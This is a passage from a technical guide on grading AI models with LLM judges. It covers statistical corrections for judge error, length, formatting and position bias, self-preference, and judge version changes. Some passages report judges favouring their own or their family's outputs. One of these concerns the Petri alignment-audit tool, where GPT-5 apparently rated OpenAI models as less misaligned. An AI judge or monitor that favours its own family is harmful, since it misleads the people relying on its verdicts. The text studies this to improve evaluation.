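The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different prompts. According to the scorer, telling the model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral request to reconsider. According to the reference rater, the increase was only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The scorer overstated the increase by 7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. For another pair of prompts, the scorer's and the rater's estimates differed by less than half a point.

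Crayton's study compares prompts, not models, but the same formula applies to both. Its reference raters are also language models, so the 7 points measure disagreement between automatic graders. No person checked which grader was right.

Ruling out a difference in error rates takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires about 292 truly acceptable responses under each prompt. A pass/fail judge with a specificity of 0.80 wrongly passes 20% of bad responses, which is in the same range, so comparing its error rates on A and B would require roughly 292 bad responses from each model. If A's true pass rate is 80%, the suite yields only 40 bad responses from A.

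### Correcting with the Rogan-Gladen formula

The calculation that turned B's 75% into 73% is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Correcting a model's pass rate for the judge's errors requires human labels on enough good responses to estimate sensitivity and enough bad ones to estimate specificity. The mix of good and bad responses doesn't have to match the suite, so the evaluator can label extra failures, provided they are typical of the model's failures. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the observed pass rate is 30%, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it takes about 200 human labels to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points.

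Labelling only one model's responses and using the judge's error rates on them for the other models would save a lot of work. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether a response is good or bad. But the shared correction doesn't help decide which of two models is better. Fiedler shows that it divides the observed gap by J, which widens the gap without changing the order. In biology with Mistral Large, the verdicts put the wrong model ahead by 12.7 points, and dividing by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38 widened that gap to 33 points.

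The same thing happens with A and B. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates only on A's responses, the correction gives B 73%, even if B's true rate is 85% because the judge is less sensitive on B's responses. A then appears to lead by 6.7 points, which is further from the truth than the raw lead of five points. Li found this on real coding agents, where reusing the older version's error rates for the newer one raised the average error in the estimated gap from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of that increase probably comes from noise in the estimated error rates, since the correction divides that noise by J too.

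Separate labels for each model remove the systematic error, but not the noise. When Fiedler corrected the biology results with separate error rates, the estimated gap was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The judge's J on Gemma 3 was so close to zero that dividing by it made the estimate too imprecise to be useful. The problem was milder for Crayton, where a correction based on 48 calibration responses per prompt reduced an apparent 11.3-point gap to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

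### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates the judge's net error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator labels a random sample of a model's responses by hand, subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate, and adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on all the responses.

Suppose people label 50 random responses from B and pass 42, while the judge passes 37 of the same 50. The judge's pass rate is ten points too low on this sample, so the evaluator adds ten points to the judge's 75% for B, which gives an estimated pass rate of 85%. The evaluator then does the same for A with a sample of A's responses.

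PPI needs a random sample. Suppose the evaluator deliberately chose 25 good and 25 bad responses from B. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, the judge would pass about 26 of them, one more than people do. PPI would then lower B's pass rate to 73%, even though the judge is underrating B. Rogan-Gladen would handle this sample correctly because it estimates the judge's error rates on good and bad responses separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason when the calibration set and the test set have different pass rates.

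An evaluator can still oversample likely failures by setting each response's chance of selection beforehand and giving more weight to labelled responses that were less likely to be picked. Ameur and colleagues used this kind of weighting. In their four-agent test, random human audits kept the average error in every agent's pass rate below 0.3 points. In another simulation, with more varied transcripts, labelling a random 12% of each agent's episodes left a typical error of about two points. A correction based on separate error rates for each kind of transcript was still off by 7.7 points after 4,800 calibration labels.

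A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts more weight the more closely they follow the human labels. When the verdicts carry little information, the estimate stays close to the average of the human labels, so a poor judge does less damage than it does with Rogan-Gladen. In Fiedler's maths comparison, PPI++ estimated the gap to within about a point of its true value with either judge.

In biology it ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead, giving 14.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 13.7 with Gemma 4 31B, when the true lead was 4.8. The true lead was below the 95% interval with Mistral Large and only just inside it with Gemma 4 31B. Both judges were so weak at judging Gemma 3's answers that the estimates depended mostly on the human-labelled questions, which were the same for both judges and probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

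### How many human labels can a judge save?

If every model needs its own human labels, a judge is worth using only if it reduces the number needed. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a limit on this reduction in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (2025). As Li reports the result, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 gives a maximum factor of 1.33, and a factor of 2 requires a correlation of about 0.71.

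*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how close each method comes to this limit. The table applies them to A and B, assuming the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on A and 0.85 on B, and a specificity of 0.80 on both. It shows how many human labels alone would match the precision of 100 randomly sampled human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts.

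| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 129 | 42 |
| PPI | 200 | 88 |
| PPI++ | 229 | 142 |

For B, Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI are worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 100 labels. PPI++ reaches the limit for both models, but on B it saves only about 30% of the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the labelled responses are a random sample of those under test.

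Tests on real data also suggest modest savings. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, none gave a more precise result than human grading alone with the same number of labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than human grading alone.

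Savings can be even smaller when estimating the gap between two models, because models tend to pass and fail many of the same scenarios. Li derives that the judge's contribution falls by half if the judge has the same error rates on both models, the models' true results have a correlation of 0.5, and the judge's errors on them are unrelated. Under these conditions, a judge that makes 100 labels worth 229 for one model's pass rate makes them worth only about 165 for the gap. In Li's coding study, which used test results on 80 tasks instead of human labels, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the gap by just 5%.

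Asking the judge the same question repeatedly can't replace human labels either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven open-weight models. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts were only as informative as one or two independent ones, because a judge that misjudged an answer once usually did so again.

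All these savings depend on having far more judged responses than labelled ones. A and B have only 200 responses each, so people could label all 400, which would make correction unnecessary. If that costs too much, the evaluator can draw scenarios at random within each category and have people label both models' responses to each one. That gives a direct estimate of the true gap and shows whether the judge's errors differ between the two models.

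## Do judges favour some models' answers?

A judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's because it responds to features outside the rubric, such as length, formatting or a familiar style. Even a weak preference can matter. Model A leads model B by 160 passes to 150, so five undeserved passes for A and five undeserved fails for B would account for the whole lead.

### Length and formatting

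A longer answer can look more thorough even if the extra words add nothing. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict for all these pairs.

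The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or markdown answer minus how often it chose the other. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or markdown answer.

| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
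| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias differs between model families. Llama and the Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance. All five judges still chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time on 25 further pairs where the shorter answer was cut off.

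The preference for markdown was larger and more widespread. Two people compared 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown was just easier to read. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Soumik measured choices between pairs of answers. A narrow pass criterion probably leaves less room for the judge's preferences, because a formatted answer and a plain one can both pass. These preferences matter most when an answer only just meets or misses the criterion.

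### How length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval is an early benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A model could raise its win rate by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

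Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use a similar correction for any pair of models:

probability that the judge prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_j − θ_i − w·x))

Here θ is a model's strength, and x describes the answers' length, their formatting and whether they come from the judge's own family. The weights w, estimated from the judge's choices, measure how much each feature sways the judge. If two models are equally strong, but one writes longer answers and w·x is 0.5 in its favour, that model would win 62% of the comparisons. Ranking the models by θ removes this advantage.

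The correction can go too far, because a regression adjusts for length whether it comes from padding or useful detail. If a model's longer answers are better because they cover more, the correction also removes some of the credit for that.

Remeli and Hardt tested the correction on five benchmarks with known answers, ranking between 10 and 27 models on each. It barely changed the rankings, which were already close to the models' true order of accuracy. With the small model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, at most 8.9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks, and 20% on the fifth. However, the models ranged from tiny open models to Claude Opus 4, and the main analysis dropped models within a percentage point of each other. A moderate bias is unlikely to reorder models that far apart, but could easily reorder two that are nearly tied.

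### Repetition after the final answer

Some models fail to stop after giving their answer and repeat the last sentence, or even the whole question and answer. Remeli and Hardt call this *echo*. To test whether echo affects judging, they took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and added three repetitions to one answer in each pair. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the repetitions were in the first answer and rose to 81% when they were in the second.

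The penalty depended on whether the judge could use correctness to choose between the answers. When only one answer was correct, adding echo had no clear effect, although the confidence interval includes a modest one. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge relied on echo instead. These pairs made up almost 58% of all comparisons.

Marking down answers with echo made the ranking more accurate in these benchmarks, because those answers were also more likely to be wrong. But in a suite with pass criteria, a correct refusal should still pass if a repeated sentence follows it. An evaluator who sees echo in one model's responses should check that the judge isn't failing those responses because of the echo.

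### Position in pairwise choice

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Soumik found almost no sign of this when the two answers were identical, with a score of 0.04 or less for all five judges. But identical answers are an easy case, because the judge can detect that they match and call a tie.

Order seems to matter more when the answers differ but are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed judges such pairs in both orders and counted how often they chose one designated answer both times. A judge unaffected by order should do so in about half the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 34% and the small Llama 3.2 3B in less than 1%. These figures imply that swapping the order changed the choice in about 16%, 32% and 99% of pairs, though unusable replies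 would also lower the count.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if it chooses the same answer both times. Grading each answer on its own avoids the problem.

### Self-preference, or better answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to grade its own or its family's answers more favourably than their quality warrants. One proposed mechanism is familiarity. A language model gives a high probability to text like its own, and it may grade probable text more highly. Another proposed mechanism is self-recognition. An earlier study found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

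A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this seems to be the main reason. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten then graded every set on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and the other models' sets 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

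To separate quality from bias, an evaluator needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested. With human labels or an answer key, the evaluator can check whether the judge's sensitivity is higher, or its specificity lower, on its own answers than on other models' answers.

Yang and colleagues instead looked for answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

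LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of these pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, with a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others', and three showed no clear bias, so self-preference depends on the judge.

The method depends on the two scorers, but their scores differed by more than 0.5 points, twice the margin that counted as equal, on 28% of answers. Some of the "equal" pairs must therefore have contained a better answer, and a judge that correctly chose its own would look biased. The baseline also doesn't fully remove the effect of a general preference for a style. A judge that favours heavily formatted answers, and writes them, will choose its own more often than the baseline even if it favours other models' formatted answers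 just as much. This is equally unfair when comparing models, but a remedy aimed at self-recognition wouldn't fix it.

Chae and colleagues used the other judges' scores to measure quality. Their statistical model estimated how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were, then checked whether judges gave their own sets extra points. The average extra was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With all ten judges it was 0.18 points, but this was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed the bias to differ between judges. The bias differed greatly between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

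Lists of story ingredients also have no writing style, so this test removed the most likely cue for self-preference. The result can be different with written text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and grade each other's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured each other, possibly because they share components and training data. These scores are in standard deviations, so they show which models favoured which, but not by how many points.

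### Labels that name the author

A judge can favour work that the prompt labels as its own, even without recognising it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched sets that a judge had scored about equally and showed each one twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label was sometimes false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own, and who had actually chosen them made no significant difference.

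This design gives the clearest evidence of bias, because the content is identical and only the label changes. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, six judges raised scores for work labelled "own" and lowered scores for work labelled as foreign. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for foreign work.

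The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. The evaluator can avoid the effect by leaving the author out of the judge's prompt.

### How much can the choice of judge change a ranking?

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and then graded all the answers. The table shows the average scores out of ten, with one response per question.

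| Model graded | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

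Three models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first in its own scores but came last in the average of all five judges. This is as much evidence of Qwen's weakness as a judge as of self-preference, because Qwen scored all five models within 0.15 points of each other.

GPT-5.2 is a better example of self-preference. It scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while the three judges other than these two models scored it 0.16 points below Gemini on average. Gemini also ranked itself first, but its lead of 0.17 points over GPT-5.2 was almost exactly what the other three judges found, so ranking itself first doesn't necessarily show bias.

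The same five models also took MindEval, a test of mental health support in which the model holds a ten-turn conversation with a simulated patient. All five judges except Qwen ranked the models in the same order, with Claude first and Qwen last.

Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the greater stability. MindEval's clinical rubric may leave less room for judges' stylistic preferences, and its scores vary less between scenarios and between repeated conversations. The gap between the models' scores probably matters at least as much. Averaged across the five judges, the top three models on MT-Bench score within 0.14 points of each other on a ten-point scale. On MindEval, Claude leads by half a point on a five-point scale, so a judge would need a much stronger bias to change the winner.

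MindEval's judges may still have been biased, even though the order of the models was stable. Claude and GPT-5.2 both scored Claude higher, but Claude put itself 1.45 points ahead of GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 put Claude only 0.29 points ahead. Claude also gave every model except itself lower scores than the average judge did.

A judge's strictness can also vary between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. This variation doesn't by itself change the models' ranking, as long as the judge is equally strict with every target model.

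The first release of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool for automated alignment audits, included a similar comparison. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and o4-mini), two Claude models (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same transcripts for misaligned behaviour. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did. Its ratings of other companies' models were closer to the other judges' ratings.

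Anthropic calls its evidence of family bias slight, which seems right. The comparison has no human labels, so GPT-5 could have scored the OpenAI models correctly while the other judges were too harsh. The judges are also noisy. When the same judge scored the transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

o4-mini had a different problem. It tended to give either the lowest or the highest score and consistently underrated concerning transcripts, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge. Anthropic had written the judge's prompt with Claude Opus 4.1 in mind, which may explain some of this.

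### Using an outside judge and hiding the author

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison, which for A and B means a model from a third provider. This prevents direct self-preference, but the judge can still prefer one model's style. If A writes long, heavily formatted answers and B writes short, plain ones, Soumik's results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro would favour A even though it is related to neither. Koyama and colleagues also found that models can favour another developer's model. DeepSeek-VL2, for instance, favoured GPT-4o's captions.

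Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort and removes the effect of labels, but the response itself still contains clues to which model wrote it. Even in the story-ingredient experiment, where the models wrote no text, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had chosen a set of ingredients 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Written answers contain many more clues, and some models state their own name.

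An evaluator can also remove formatting or have another model rewrite every response in a neutral style. Removing formatting is usually safe if the pass criterion doesn't mention it. Rewriting is riskier because it could change the correct verdict, for example by softening a harmful instruction or making a hesitant answer firm.

Changing the grading method may also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer on its own, but most of it remained. The test doesn't show whether the improvement came from the five separate questions or from comparing the answers directly.

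### Averaging and rotating judges

An evaluator can have several judges grade every response, then average their scores or take a majority vote. Averaging reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. If one judge in five gives its own family ten points too many, the average is two points too high. But averaging doesn't treat every target equally. Anthropic averaged over two Claude models, two OpenAI models and one Google model, so a target from xAI or Moonshot had no judge from its own developer.

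Averaging also multiplies the number of calls to judges. Zhu and colleagues instead propose rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the responses. The judges' average differences in strictness then cancel, and each response needs only one call.

Rotation works best when the evaluator can make several judge calls per scenario and collects a new response from the target for each call. Let n be the number of scenarios, B the number of judge calls per scenario and K the number of judges. The variance between judges' average scores is σ_γ², the variance between repeated responses is σ_β², and the remaining noise is σ_ε². The table leaves out the variance between scenarios, which is the same for every method.

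| Method | Variance of a model's score | Different winner from the full panel, MT-Bench, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | σ_γ² + (σ_β² + σ_ε²) / nB | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | (σ_γ² + σ_β² + σ_ε²) / nB | 33% |
| All K judges on each response | (K σ_β² + σ_ε²) / nB | 27% |
| Rotation | (σ_β² + σ_ε²) / nB | 20% |

Grading more responses with a single judge does not reduce σ_γ². Even at 50 calls per scenario, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel about half the time, while rotating judges did so in 0.2% of trials. Having every judge grade each response also removes σ_γ², but the same number of calls then covers fewer new responses. On MindEval, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel in 20% of trials, while every method with several judges picked the same winner as the panel in all trials.

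These figures measure how well each method reproduces the average of the five judges, not how often it picks the better model. If all five overrate the same model, rotation will too. A weak judge also counts as much as a strong one. Qwen supplied a fifth of the verdicts, although its ranking on MT-Bench had a correlation of only 0.30 with the panel's.

For A and B, an evaluator could rotate five judges over the 200 scenarios, giving each judge ten scenarios from every category. The same judge should grade both models' responses to a scenario, so that differences in strictness between judges don't affect the gap between the models. This takes 400 calls, the same as using one judge. The assignment of judges to scenarios then becomes part of the fixed judge, so the evaluator has to keep it for any model added later.

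### Why a large panel may add little

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If K judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5, five are worth 1.67, and 32 are worth 1.94. No number of judges would be worth more than two.

Real panels can come close to this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three tasks about what can be inferred from a short text. The models were wrong on the same items so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The researchers also found that the split of the panel's votes matched the split among human labellers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item would, and they estimate that adding any number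 of similar judges would raise this to 4.0 at most.

Those tasks involve labelling short texts, so the exact numbers may not apply to grading responses against a rubric. In the September 2026 tests of yes-or-no rubric items, three strong judges shared few errors, so a panel can correct more of them. But a majority vote still keeps every mistake that two of the three judges share, such as accepting partial evidence as proof that an agent followed a rule.

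A panel of judges that make different mistakes can therefore be better than a panel of the most accurate judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members. The replacements were less accurate, ranking between 15th and 32nd, but the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate because the judges they replaced had largely duplicated the others. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements required items with known answers.

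## Is a fixed judge stable, and what happens when it is replaced?

Suppose the evaluator adds model C to the comparison a year after grading A and B. C's pass rate is comparable with theirs only if the judge still grades the same way. But even a pinned judge can give different verdicts on the same response, and its provider can change or withdraw it.

### What the evaluator has to pin

The evaluator has to pin the judge's model version, prompt, rubric and settings, as well as the code that reads the verdict from the judge's reply and the *fallback*, which is what the code records when it can't find a verdict. If the evaluator downloads the judge's weights, a revision hash identifies the exact version.

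In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the code couldn't parse a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from unparseable first-round replies rather than the debate.

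Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, handled a similar problem better. The judges scored essays on a scale with steps of 40 points but sometimes returned a score between steps, such as 100. Sunkavalli's code rounded these to the nearest allowed score, using a rule set in advance, and also kept the original.

The evaluator should store the prompt and the code outside the provider's platform. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and its Evals platform, which includes graders.

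### Why a pinned judge can still change its verdict

A hosted model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable word. The provider's servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round the results, a different order gives slightly different probabilities. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. The provider can also change its hardware or software without changing the model's name.

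Grynets and colleagues found that one judge, which checked database migrations in the EPAM testbed, changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) estimated that regrading alone changed 7.3% of verdicts. Adapting the criteria to Japanese healthcare changed 17.7% of verdicts on the modified criteria, but regrading noise could account for a good part of that.

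Judges that give scores also vary. The Petri judges' repeat scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic considers some variation useful for exploratory work, because it makes the judge less likely to underrate a whole group of concerning transcripts. That makes sense when searching for bad behaviour, but when comparing two models the variation only adds noise.

At a rate of 16.2%, regrading A's 200 responses would change about 32 verdicts. Some would change from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, partly canceling out. If the changes are independent, A's total would typically move by about six passes, and the gap between A and B would move by about eight, which is almost as large as A's lead of ten. At 7.3%, the gap would still move by about five.

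A majority vote over several calls reduces this noise but improves accuracy little. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls per essay were enough for reasonably repeatable scores. But on three of four sets of English essays, the judges' scores were further from a trained human's scores than a second trained human's were.

A hosted judge's average accuracy can stay stable even if individual verdicts change. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, used GPT-4.1 with HealthBench's original prompt and settings. On 3,000 of the physician-graded cases, its macro-F1 was 0.707, close to the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. This check is inexpensive to run before adding a new target, but it can miss verdict changes that offset each other.

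### When the provider retires the judge

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the same GPT-4.1 version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, on 14 January 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. After the shutdown, anyone without special access who wants to test a new model on HealthBench will need a different grader, and the new score won't be directly comparable with the published ones.

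OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice, so they are a poor choice of judge. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but an evaluator can't count on this.

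Other benchmarks have the same problem. Scale Labs names o3-mini-2025-01-31 as the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions with fixed answers, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date. Replacing it will probably do less damage than replacing HealthBench's judge, because the Humanity's Last Exam judge only compares a final answer with a stored one.

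*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether a database query answers a user's question. OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December 2026. In the summer it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Two evaluators who followed this advice a few months apart would have chosen different judges.

Access to a judge can also end in the middle of a study. Sunkavalli's judges included Claude Sonnet 4, which graded all the Portuguese essays before its provider restricted access to it as a legacy model. When Sunkavalli then sent it the 12 test essays used to check whether each judge had changed, every request failed, and the study has no English results for it.

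### What changes with a new version

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as evaluators sometimes expect, using three pairs of open-weight models. The old and new versions in each pair scored the same research proposals, which came from machine-learning conference submissions with known reviews. The table shows the change in mean score in standard deviations, how well each version separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and how much of the top 30% changed.

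| Change of judge | Change in mean score | Separation, old → new | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.33 | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.11 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 86% |

Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and Gemma's small shift could be chance. The new Qwen and Gemma versions were much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, although that test used only 12 of each. Some of the turnover in the top 30% probably comes from sampling noise, since the judges ran at temperature 0.6.

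Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depended largely on how the ranking broke ties. Two random selections of 30% would differ in about 70% of their members, so a turnover of 59% isn't far from chance.

The new Mistral version still detected differences between the proposals. Its written reasons were specific to each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. A version change that works on one suite can therefore fail on another, and a prompt that suits the old judge may not suit the new one.

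Sunkavalli audited five version changes, including two between versions of Claude Sonnet and one from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. The judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Sunkavalli registered the analysis plan before collecting the data. All five changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain, and the largest shift was 133 points. Anyone who changed judges between two groups of students could mistake such a shift for a real difference between the groups. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so changes in its software could have caused part of the shifts.

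Correlation with human scores does not measure how strict a judge is. The 12 judges all correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart. If the suite uses a pass mark, such a difference changes which responses pass.

Yang, Hou and Yang instead compared the accuracy of four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. After correcting for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain, and only on two of the four datasets. Accuracy on answer pairs changed by no more than 2.2 points between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

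Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40% of responses if they make their mistakes on different ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new release of the judge model will give the same verdicts just because its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Why a more accurate judge still breaks the series

Suppose the original judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both A and B, as in the earlier example. It gave B 150 passes, although only about 147 of B's responses were good. The evaluator then replaces it with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.96, and grades model C with the new judge.

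C has 150 good responses and 50 bad ones. The new judge passes 144 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones, for a total of 146. C is about three scenarios better than B but appears to be four worse, because the old judge passed more of B's bad responses than the new judge passes of C's.

If the new judge graded all three models, it would rank them correctly, giving A about 155 passes on average, C 146 and B 143. The problem comes from comparing verdicts from different judges, and the new judge's greater accuracy doesn't solve it.

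### Regrading, anchor sets and open weights

The simplest remedy is to have the new judge regrade every stored response. This works even if A and B are no longer available. It is also cheap for short responses. Pei and colleagues paid an average of $0.007 per query with o3, and at that price regrading 400 responses would cost $2.80. Agent transcripts are much longer and cost far more to regrade. A leaderboard that kept only the scores can't use this method.

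The human labels in the calibration set also remain valid, because the responses haven't changed. The evaluator can estimate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with those labels, without collecting more.

Having both judges grade the same responses during an overlap period shows how much the change of judge affects the results. The old judge's stored verdicts can be reused for this comparison, but running it once more before it shuts down is still worthwhile because it shows how many verdicts change between runs of the same judge. If 20 of A's verdicts differ between the two judges but 15 differ between two runs of the old one, the new version has changed little. Grading costs twice as much for targets that arrive during the overlap.

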